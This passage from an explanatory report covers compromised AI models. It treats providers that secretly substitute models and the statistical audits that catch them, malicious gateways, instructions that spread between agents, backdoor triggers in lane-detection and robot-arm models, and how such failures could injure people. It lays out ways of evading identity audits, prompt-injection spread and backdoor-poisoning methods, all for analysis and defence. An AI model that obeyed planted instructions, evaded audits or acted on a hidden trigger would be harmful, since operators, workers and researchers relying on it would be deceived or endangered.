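These examples show how sellers deceive customers, but not how often. A fingerprint is also an inference from the answers, not a direct observation of the seller's computers. Still, a buyer who paid for GPT-5 and got GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, has lost money, and any safety tests the buyer ran on the real GPT-5 don't apply to the model they received. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that undisclosed substitution can invalidate research that used the service, because the researchers have attributed their results to the wrong model.

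### Testing a service's identity

A user can check whether a service is running the advertised model by sending the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of that model, then comparing the answers. The answers won't match exactly even if the provider is honest, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. Asking the model its name doesn't help, since the provider can give it any name in the system prompt.

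Honest services also use different settings. A common one is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Providers may discourage repetition or add their own system prompt. A test that compares answers with only one set of settings could wrongly flag an honest provider as fraudulent.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these differences from substitution. Its test uses surprisal, which measures how unexpected an answer is to the advertised model. If that model gives a token a probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. In outline, the test has four steps:

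1. Collect a batch of answers from the service.
2. Calculate how far each answer's surprisal is from what the advertised model would normally produce.
3. Find the single temperature that brings the average difference to zero. This removes changes in settings that affect the whole batch.
4. Count the answers that are still unusual, and flag the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

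The last step is useful when a provider substitutes only some answers, because an answer from another model tends to stand out from the rest of the batch, whereas a changed temperature shifts every answer a little.

Suppose 1 percent of an honest service's answers are unusual by this measure, compared with 60 percent of a substitute's. An honest service would average two unusual answers in 200. If auditors flagged any service with seven or more, they would wrongly flag an honest one about once in 200 audits. A dishonest provider that substituted 5 percent of its answers would average about eight unusual ones, and an audit would catch it roughly two times in three. If the provider substituted only 1 percent, an audit would catch it about one time in 25.

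According to its developer, TokenRhythm Technologies, API-TAIL can detect low rates of substitution with few queries and keeps false alarms under control across various honest providers. The auditor needs token probabilities from the advertised model, which are easier to get for an open model than for a closed one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists several ways a provider can evade tests of whether it is running the advertised model. The provider can run a quantized version, whose answers differ only slightly from the original's. It can randomly mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute. It can recognize standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also withhold information that an auditor would use, such as token probabilities. Customers can make their tests harder to recognize by choosing questions from their everyday requests.

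A provider who substitutes models to save money has to do it often, which gives the customer many chances to notice. But an attacker who wants to send the warehouse company one false instruction can use the genuine model for every other request. An audit is also unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Statistical tests are therefore much better at detecting fraud than targeted attacks. Attestation could give stronger evidence, but only if the provider supports it.

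### Intermediaries that change requests or replies

Many customers reach a model through a reseller or a gateway, a program that connects them to several providers. This intermediary can read every message even if the connections are encrypted, because the customer's connection ends at the intermediary, which opens a separate one to the provider.

Suppose a warehouse manager writes, "Send six robots to dock 3, but keep them out of aisle 4 until the repair crew leaves." A malicious intermediary could delete the instruction about aisle 4. The genuine model would then plan a route through aisle 4 that is sensible for the request it received. The intermediary could instead edit the model's reply. If the customer uses a coding agent, changing the name of one software library might be enough to make the agent install malware.

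Researchers have begun to study attacks by malicious intermediaries separately from model substitution. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) cites *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which measures these attacks in the language-model supply chain. Attackers depend on intermediaries too. ARTEX, the agent that uploaded malware to Hugging Face, used GPT-5.4 through a third-party reseller, which may have been able to read the agent's prompts.

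Identity tests can miss a malicious intermediary because the genuine model writes nearly all the replies. The customer could send some requests directly to the provider and compare the results, but the intermediary might alter only rare requests. Connecting directly avoids the problem. Where that isn't possible, the provider could sign each reply together with the request it received, because a signature on the reply alone would still be valid if the intermediary had changed the request.

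### Compromised members of a group

Some systems divide work among several AI agents. One might read incoming orders, for example, while another plans routes and a third sends tasks to the robots. If each agent trusts the others' messages, an attacker who compromises one can influence the rest.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, stresses that an attacker may insert malicious content long before it has any effect. An agent might read a harmful instruction in a document, save it in memory and later pass it to another agent. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes an attack in which instructions planted in one agent copy themselves through the network like a computer virus.

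Whether malicious instructions spread between agents depends on how many agents receive them and how often those agents obey. If each compromised agent contacts three others and each of those has a 20 percent chance of obeying, it compromises 0.6 new agents on average, and the attack tends to die out. If the chance is 50 percent, the average is 1.5, and the attack tends to grow until it runs out of new agents. Limiting which agents can contact one another therefore helps even if the agents get no better at recognizing malicious instructions.

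Research on these attacks is limited. Only 4 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed came from their search on groups of agents, though sources from their other searches may also cover the subject. Across all types of attack, they found 660 pairings of an attack with a suggested safeguard. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them (42 percent).

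A similar problem can affect robots that share information. If the warehouse robots report to one another which aisles are clear, an attacker who controls one robot could make it report an occupied aisle as clear. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, meaning that a member of a group may send false messages, or different messages to different members, instead of stopping.

One defense is to require agreement among several members. The *Large Language Model Agent* survey describes BlockAgents, which uses a consensus procedure to resist Byzantine attacks among software agents. In a group of five warehouse robots, a majority vote would override one false report if the other four had seen the aisle and reported it correctly, but often only one robot is close enough to see it. The robots also run the same vision model, so if it has a backdoor, a worker's yellow sticker could trigger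 it in all five.

The voting rule also affects what compromised robots can do. If one report of a person is enough to close an aisle, a compromised robot can stop work but cannot open the aisle by itself. Under a majority rule, a few compromised robots could stop work or open the aisle.

Voting doesn't help if every robot gets its information from the same compromised server. Forty robots using the same false map, for example, would all agree. *SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a review of security for robots that use large models, warns that a compromised cloud service can manipulate the information a robot's model receives and so influence what the robot does.

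### Hard cases

**A genuine model with hostile instructions.** If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the company's agent obeys them, the agent is not a hostile instance under the definition, because the attacker controls part of the input but not the model. Replacing the model with an identical copy would not help, so the company should block the page and limit what the agent can do. The timdedid files, by contrast, are hostile instances even if their weights are genuine, because the attacker controlled the template that people downloaded with them. The same is true of a service whose operator secretly adds hostile instructions to every customer's prompt.

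An agent that obeys a malicious web page can pose much the same practical risk to other agents in its group as a hostile instance would, because they trust its messages and the attacker influences what those messages contain.

**A cheaper model substituted for profit.** The seller controls the model and deliberately deceives the people who rely on it. It makes sense to count this as a hostile instance, but to record the motive as fraud rather than sabotage. The seller may want customers to get good answers, if only so that they keep paying. In the Gemini example, customers may even have received a newer model than the one advertised. A provider who changes the temperature or quantizes a model without mentioning it is a weaker case, better described as poor disclosure unless the provider has made a false claim about the model.

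**A malicious participant in shared training.** In federated learning, many machines train copies of the same model on their own data and send the changes in their weights to a server, which averages them. Suppose forty warehouse robots do this every night, and an attacker controls one. The server divides the total change by forty, so if the other robots send no change to a weight, the attacker's robot has to send a change of 200 to raise it by 5. A server that accepted no change larger than 0.1 would limit the attacker to moving each weight by 0.0025 a night, although small changes to many weights might still add up to a backdoor.

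The compromised robot is a hostile member of the training group, but the company still controls the shared model. A successful attack would produce a poisoned model rather than a hostile instance. Disconnecting the robot would stop further poisoning, but the other thirty-nine would still have the altered weights. The company would also have to restore a version of the model from before the attack and repeat the later training without that robot's contributions.

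## How a compromised model can injure people

A compromised model is a set of files, and it can't hurt anybody until something acts on what it produces. For an attack on the warehouse company's vision model to injure a worker, four things have to be true at once:

1. The attack changes or withholds one of the model's outputs.
2. That output affects a physical action (or, in a hospital, a medical decision).
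3. No independent safeguard stops the action.
4. A person is in a position to be hurt.

Preventing any one of these prevents the injury, even if the backdoor stays in the model.

### Changing or withholding an output

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, uses the term "AI corruption" for any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that makes its results missing, inaccurate or misleading. The definition includes accidents such as fog in front of a camera. It covers deleted models as well as backdoored ones because it includes missing results.

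In experiments, researchers have repeatedly made models give answers that an attacker chose, and anyone with the right permissions can delete a model file. Testing a model before use doesn't rule out a hidden change. The National Academies consider it intractable to test every input that might trigger one.

One objection is that ordinary threats, such as network intrusions and malicious insiders, often matter more than attacks aimed at the AI. An attacker who has taken over a robot's motor controller could drive the robot into a worker without touching the model, which is a good reason to secure the controller first. However, some attackers can reach a model's supplier but not the robot. A backdoor also makes the failure look like an ordinary mistake, which can help an attacker avoid an investigation.

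### Connecting the output to an action

A vision model that is harmless on an engineer's laptop can be dangerous once it controls motors. Feng and colleagues point out that a machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matches types of attack with the dangers they could cause, rather than with recorded accidents. For example, it links backdoors in planning to malicious plans, and backdoors in a robot's actions to loss of control.

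One wrong answer often has no physical effect. A warehouse robot might process ten camera frames a second, and its route planner can ignore a single odd frame. Suppose an uncompromised model misses a worker in 2 percent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same worker in five frames in a row would be about three in a billion. The real chance would be much higher, because consecutive frames look alike and misses therefore cluster.

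A backdoor makes consecutive misses likely because the yellow sticker stays on the worker from frame to frame. Even if each frame were independent, a model with an attack success rate of 94 percent would miss the worker in five consecutive frames about 73 percent of the time.

In medicine an output can do harm without moving anything. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort brain scans by urgency, and a backdoor makes it rank a scan showing a bleed as routine. A doctor will eventually read the scan, but perhaps too late. Some devices act without waiting for a doctor. Bagley and colleagues include the brain's motor, hormonal and autonomic signals among the things an attacker might target through a brain-computer interface. (Autonomic signals regulate functions such as heartbeat.)

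### The 2018 death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case shows how a perception error can lead to a death, although no attack was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

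The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was traveling at about 71 km/h (44 mph) when its sensors first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she was stationary or traveling along the next lane |
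| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking toward the car's lane. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

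Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters away when the software recognized the emergency. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, and the car would have needed about 27 meters to stop at that rate. Police determined that it could brake at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters, not counting the time the brakes need to take full effect. But Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and it hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph).

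Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system took control. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three. Volvo's own simulation assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

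The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

The Tempe crash is weaker evidence about models than people sometimes suppose, because Uber's engineers chose the rules that discarded an object's history and delayed braking, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

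Still, the crash shows that a perception error can kill when one safeguard is off and the safety driver is inattentive. An attacker might have caused the same result by making the software keep changing its classification of the woman, without making her invisible to it. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, but those trips did not reveal how the software would handle this situation.

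### Triton: an attack on the safeguard

Many industrial plants have a safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts down a process when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, malware called Triton reached such a system at a refinery outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges over the attack against a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defense ministry.

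According to the indictment, he and others designed the malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. This would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. But the malware caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the refinery down twice. The group also tried and failed to break into a US company that ran similar refineries, according to the indictment. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them.

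People disagree about how deadly the attackers meant Triton to be. SecurityWeek identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia and quotes the head of the security company Dragos, who called Triton the first malware "specifically designed to kill people". ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial security, was more cautious. Its *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) explains that a disabled safety system does not make a properly working plant misbehave. To hurt anyone, the attackers would also have had to disrupt the process the safety system protected, or wait for an accident.

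Triton shows that attackers may target the safeguards meant to prevent an accident, although it did not attack a machine-learning model and the Justice Department describes no injuries. Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chance that a machine fails by the chance that its safeguard fails at the same time. That calculation doesn't work if someone can disable the safeguard and then trigger the backdoor. The shutdowns also suggest that designing safety controllers to stop the process when they detect a fault in themselves is a good defense.

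### Safeguards and what they miss

A safeguard is independent only if it keeps working when a failure or attack affects the model. The main options protect against different dangers.

Force limits restrict how hard a machine can hit or press on someone. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists limits for force, pressure and energy. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 100-kilogram warehouse robot has about 113 joules at 1.5 meters per second but 12.5 joules at 0.5 meters per second. Limits based on contact don't help if the robot is carrying a blade or a hot liquid, or if a gentle push knocks someone off a ladder. They also can't make a collision with a car safe. A limit isn't independent if it is a software setting that the attacker can change.

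An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine directly, usually with a button. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second covers 1.5 meters in the second a worker takes to react, then about 1.1 meters more while braking. The button should act on the motors and brakes through its own circuit, because a signal that passes through a compromised computer may never arrive. A machine that must be fail-operational, such as a car on a motorway, also needs a safer option than stopping immediately.

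A rule-based monitor checks the machine's behavior without using the model. For example, a laser scanner near the floor could stop the robot whenever anything comes within two meters of it. The scanner wouldn't react to the color of a sticker, so the backdoor couldn't make it ignore the worker. But it could miss someone leaning into the robot's path above the beam. Engineers might also loosen the rule because it stops the robots too often. Uber delayed emergency braking because of a similar problem.

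Some monitors check for a decline in the model's performance instead. The National Academies recommend testing these monitors by simulating a backdoor attack and checking that they detect it. They are suited to attacks that make the model worse in general, but they could miss a backdoor that causes one dangerous mistake a month, because average performance would hardly change.

Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action or take over when something goes wrong. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. That night, she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calls the underlying problem automation complacency, meaning that people pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

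Even an attentive person can approve a bad decision. In *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid operator who gets advice from an AI assistant. An attacker corrupts a document or model update that the assistant depends on, causing it to recommend an unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Human approval is more useful when the person has time and other evidence. For example, a doctor provides an independent check by reading a scan before seeing the model's answer, because a doctor who sees the answer first may just agree with it.

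### Why two copies of a model are not a backup

Suppose a robot has two ways of detecting people, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But if both are copies of the same backdoored model, they receive nearly the same picture when a worker wears the yellow sticker, and they make nearly the same mistake. If the attack works 94 percent of the time, they fail together in about 94 percent of those encounters, so the second copy provides almost no protection against the attack.

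An average failure rate can hide this danger. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a sticker, the backdoor adds about 9.4 joint failures per million encounters, raising the total from 1 to about 10. A safety report might still call that rate low, even though a worker with the sticker would face a joint failure in about 94% of encounters.

Systems can also fail together without an attacker. If 1 percent of each detector's failures came from a shared cause, such as dust in the air, the two would fail together about 11 times in a million. Safety engineers call these common-cause failures. A backdoor is a common cause that someone designed and can activate at will.

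Using two different models may not solve the problem, because both may come from the same downloaded base model or have learned from the same poisoned images. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised AI supplier can create this shared risk across otherwise unconnected organizations. The warehouse company would get more protection by combining its camera model with a laser scanner that follows a fixed rule. It should also update the scanner through a separate system, since an attacker who controlled a shared update server might be able to change both.

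### The chance that someone is in the way

Most of the time, a mistake by the warehouse model has no victim because nobody is in the robot's path. The risk depends on how often all the necessary conditions occur together:

injuries per shift = encounters × chance the model misses the person × chance the safeguard fails × chance the robot then hits and hurts the person

Suppose a worker crosses a robot's path 20 times a shift, the laser scanner fails in one of every 1,000 encounters, and one in ten encounters in which both the model and the scanner miss the worker ends in an injury. If an uncompromised model misses the worker 2 percent of the time, the expected rate is one injury in 25,000 shifts. If a backdoored model misses the worker 94 percent of the time when the worker wears the trigger sticker, the expected rate rises to about one injury in 530 shifts. Without the scanner, it would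 be about two injuries per shift.

With these invented numbers, the backdoor multiplies the risk by 47 and removing the scanner multiplies it by 1,000, which shows why the safeguard matters so much.

An attacker who can disable the scanner, or choose a trigger that appears only when people are nearby, can raise the risk of injury without changing the model's average accuracy. An attacker who relies on chance may wait years before anyone is hurt, and so may have little to gain. Location also matters because a warehouse can keep people out of the robots' aisles, while a car on a public road will constantly meet people who never agreed to take part in a test.

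### How injury differs from losing data

A company that loses a model can restore it from an offline copy. It can't do that with a worker's crushed hand.

A compromised model that controls a machine also leaves much less time to respond. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, which is quick for a software incident but far too slow to prevent a collision. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to take over a car moving at 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 meters before braking begins and almost 14 more while braking at 7 meters per second squared. The defense therefore has to run on the machine itself, because staff at a remote security center could not respond in time.

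One update can also affect an entire fleet. Suppose the trigger for a backdoored car appears only once in 10,000 days of driving. A single car driven daily would encounter it about once every 27 years, on average, but a fleet of 100,000 cars running the same model would encounter it about ten times a day. A backdoor that responded to a date could activate in all of them at once, causing far more crashes than emergency services could handle.

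Attackers have already used updates to reach industrial equipment. The same U.S. Department of Justice announcement describes a separate campaign between 2012 and 2014, in which Russian intelligence officers allegedly hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates for industrial control systems. They allegedly used this and other methods to install malware on more than 17,000 devices. The charges concern access to the equipment and the potential to disrupt it later, and they don't involve AI models.

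Companies can limit the damage by updating a few machines first, so that if the new model fails visibly, the others will still have the old version. This works badly for a backdoor, because its trigger may not appear during the trial. Once someone discovers the problem, the company can use the update system to replace the model on every machine in one night, provided that the attacker no longer controls that system.

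### Has this happened?

The known cases support parts of the argument that a compromised model can injure people, but none involved a documented injury caused by a pipeline attack on a model. The attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM went through the machine-learning pipeline, but the attackers wanted computing power and credentials. A perception error contributed to the death in Tempe, but nobody had attacked the car. Triton was an attack on a safeguard rather than a model, and the alleged result was two shutdowns.

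This doesn't rule out that such an injury has occurred. Without records of who changed the model, an investigator could mistake an attack for an accident.

### Safety and cybersecurity law

Vehicle makers in the European Union, Japan and many other countries must follow two United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks, including those from its suppliers, before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering. It also requires that the vehicle be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. The United States does not apply these regulations.

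The main US cybersecurity provision for medical devices is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. When applying for approval, the manufacturer has to submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. The section doesn't specifically mention training data or model weights, so a complete list of software might include little information about where the model came from.

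Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks on models more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components.

These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

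- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, or is itself such a product.

Road vehicles mostly come under the separate vehicle rules instead.

High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt from the EU's AI Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports criticism that this gives companies a reason to release risky systems early. One former negotiator of the Act warned that some systems might remain exempt indefinitely.

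The exemption is hard to apply to models that companies keep retraining. A medical device could have the same casing and software in 2029 as in 2027, but entirely different weights. Its maker would have to decide whether the new weights were a significant change in design, and therefore whether Article 15 applied.

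## Experiments on vehicles and robots

No documented injury has come from an attack on a model's pipeline, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attacked their own machines. Some researchers used simulations, and others used small, slow robots in a laboratory. Two of the studies below also used larger vehicles on roads or in a closed test area.

The success rates in these experiments don't all measure the same thing, because some researchers counted an attack as successful only if the machine did what the attacker had chosen, while others counted any failure, including failures that would have happened without an attack.

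### Traffic cones and a wrong turn

A lane-detection model marks the lane lines in a camera image, and the vehicle steers between them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training images for four such models. They assumed an attacker who supplies or labels images for a carmaker but doesn't control the training or know which algorithm the carmaker will use. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones near the lane boundary, one upright and one on its side.

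The researchers added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training pictures and redrew a lane line in each so that it led the wrong way. They measured the angle between the correct and predicted directions in 50 pictures with the cones and 50 without. The backdoored models' average errors were at most 2.8 degrees without the cones and between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees with them. In the pictures with the cones, models without a backdoor were off by at most 3.1 degrees. These are angles in the camera picture, so they don't show how sharply a car would turn.

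A second version of the attack left every label correct. Training programs usually shrink pictures first, and some shrinking methods give certain pixels much more influence than others. The researchers altered those pixels so that a picture showed a right turn at full size but a left turn with cones after shrinking. An inspector would have to look at the shrunken picture to notice the change.

Han and colleagues then tested the attack outdoors on an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo self-driving car. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left and drove into roadside trees. They present pictures and videos of these tests rather than success rates, and they don't mention emergency braking. The tests show that the attack can work on a real vehicle, but not how reliably.

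### Mud on the road and a picture of a dog

The cones have to stand in a particular place for the attack to work well. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that moving them reduced the attack's score on one model, the share of lane points that land close to where the attacker wanted them, from 94 to 55 percent. On another model, an older attack scored about 53 percent under every condition, which suggests that a trigger with no effect would score about the same. The displaced cones had therefore almost stopped working, although Han and colleagues had deliberately chosen a trigger that depended on position.

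In their BadLANE attack, Zhang and colleagues used patches of brown pixels that looked like mud. They varied the shape and position of the patches and trained a second program to adapt them to sun, shadow, rain and snow. The attack requires access only to the training data, and they normally poisoned 10 percent of it.

In a physical test, researchers put a backdoored model on a Jetbot, a small open-source robot, and drove it along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. They placed printed mud stickers on the track or dirtied up to a tenth of the camera lens, and counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane.

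In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked vehicles that used a language model, without changing the model's weights. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, turned spoken-style instructions into short programs, guided by worked examples in its prompt. The attacker poisoned 6 of the 12 examples and installed a function with a hidden defect on the vehicle, for instance through an update. The model used that function only if the instruction contained a word such as "slowly", and the function misbehaved only when a printed picture of a dog in a helmet was in the camera's view.

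They tested it on a Jetbot and then on a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle in a closed test area, where the instruction was to drive slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. The table gives the number of failed runs in both studies.

| Study and task | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Jetbot, mud stickers | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Jetbot, dirty lens | 49 of 60 | 4 of 60 (the same runs) |
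| Liu and colleagues, Jetbot, keeping in lane | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, Jetbot, following another robot | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, Jetbot, parking | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, commercial vehicle, stopping behind a box | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The commercial vehicle hit the box in all eight runs in which it recognized the picture, and in neither of the other two, where the distance and angle prevented recognition. With only ten runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, but the difference between eight collisions and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

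In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle gave a warning and began to brake during the last half second, so at least one protective function was working. It acted too late to prevent the collisions. For example, a car traveling at 30 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² for half a second still hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h.

However, an attacker who can install a function on a vehicle already has a great deal of access. The driver also has to say a trigger word, but variants of it often work. On the Jetbot, misspellings of "slowly" worked 83 percent of the time, and similar words that weren't in the poisoned examples worked more than 75 percent of the time. In a separate set of 60 Jetbot runs, the hidden code switched off the motors in 82 percent. Switching off the motors does little harm to a toy-sized robot but could be dangerous in a car on a motorway.

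BadLANE needs less access, and mud can activate it without the attacker going near the road. But an attacker who relies on natural mud can't choose when the backdoor activates, and a carmaker that tests in bad weather would probably see the failures before selling the car. The robot also ran only the backdoored model, so the tests don't show how often a model without the backdoor would leave its lane with a dirty lens.

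### How a poisoned demonstration teaches a movement

More recent experiments concern vision-language-action models, which people usually train on recorded demonstrations. An operator guides a robot arm through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movement at each moment. For a typical arm, a movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper is closed.

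Training makes the recorded movement more likely when the model receives similar inputs. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movement. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

To poison a demonstration, the attacker adds an object to the pictures or a word to the instruction and replaces the recorded movements with different ones. The training program then minimizes

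average of −log p(correct movement, given a clean input) + average of −log p(attacker's movement, given an input with the trigger)

The same instruction now comes with two different movements, depending on whether the trigger is present. The model can make both averages small only by learning to respond to the trigger, much as the traffic-sign network learned to respond to the yellow sticker.

Making an arm carry out a complete task is harder than making it fail. The arm has to make a long series of suitable movements, and each one changes the next image the model receives. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each right 99 percent of the time but cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the task only 37 percent of the time.

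### Making an arm carry out the attacker's task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tried this harder attack on three models in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations. The trigger combined a popcorn box on the table with the word "magic" in the instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the arm carried out the sequence they had chosen.

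| Model | Box only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8% | 58.7% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 41.5% | 55.0% | 48.2% |

With both parts of the trigger, the attack's success rate averaged 58.4 percent over the three models. (The introduction to *AttackVLA* gives about 43 percent for π0-fast, not 48.2.) The rate was 100 percent for OpenVLA on one group of tasks but averaged only 28 percent on the most varied group, for which the models had few demonstrations. In all three models, the word alone worked better than the box alone or both together, so adding a second trigger can weaken an attack.

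The researchers then used a real seven-joint Franka arm, with a blue cube in place of the popcorn box. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained two backdoored versions of π0-fast, one to drop a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish bin and the other to put the chicken on the plate. Over 200 trials, the attack worked 50 percent of the time. Without the trigger, the arm completed its normal task only 60 percent of the time, which would make it too unreliable for most companies to use.

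For comparison, Li and colleagues tried a printed adversarial pattern on the real arm. The arm failed its task in 42.5 percent of those trials and in one case hit the bin. It is hard to tell how much the pattern contributed, because the 42.5 percent figure counts any failure and the backdoored arm failed 40 percent of the time without its trigger.

Simple defenses worked poorly in simulation. Adding noise to the pictures left the attack's success rate against OpenVLA at about 75 percent. Using a second language model to check for suspicious instructions reduced it to 55 percent. Adding a protective sentence to the start of each instruction stopped the attack completely, but also made the arm fail every normal task.

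### The starting position as a trigger

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot arm's starting position as the trigger, because joint-angle readings are much the same in any room, while an object's appearance to a camera changes with light, distance and viewing angle. The attacker needs to alter some of the training data but doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. Someone also has to put the arm in the chosen position later, and the researchers suggest a maintenance technician, who would normally reset the joints during calibration.

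The change has to be large enough for the model to learn and small enough for people to overlook. The researchers found a suitable one with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates in each round, blends them and adds small random changes. It gave each candidate a score, with lower being better:

score = error on triggered examples + error on clean examples + penalty

The errors came from a stand-in model. The penalty was zero for small changes in the joint angles and rose steeply once the change passed a set limit.

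In the poisoned demonstrations, the researchers reversed every movement. If the operator had turned a joint 3 degrees clockwise, the altered recording showed it turning 3 degrees counterclockwise. Random movements worked less well because the model had no consistent rule to learn, and they also damaged normal performance. With one model, SmolVLA, the attack succeeded 68 to 76 percent of the time with random movements and 89 to 92 percent with reversed ones.

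The researchers tested five models on a real SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm with 3D-printable parts. Its tasks included opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. They poisoned 10 percent of the 100 recordings for each task. They report 100 trials per task and attack success rates of 89.5 to 98.3 percent. (A single set of 100 trials can't give a fractional percentage, so these rates are presumably averages of several sets.) Without the trigger, the backdoored models succeeded 78.6 to 97.1 percent of the time, at most 3.7 points below clean models. Two earlier attacks that used visible triggers succeeded only 36 to 76 percent of the time on the same arm.

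These rates look much better than the 50 percent in *AttackVLA*, but Guo and colleagues counted any failed task as a successful attack. The ACT model, for example, failed to put a block in a bin 98.3 percent of the time with the trigger and 21.4 percent without it, so the trigger accounts for about 77 percentage points. Even that may be too high, because a model without the backdoor might also do worse from an unusual starting position, and the results don't include that comparison.

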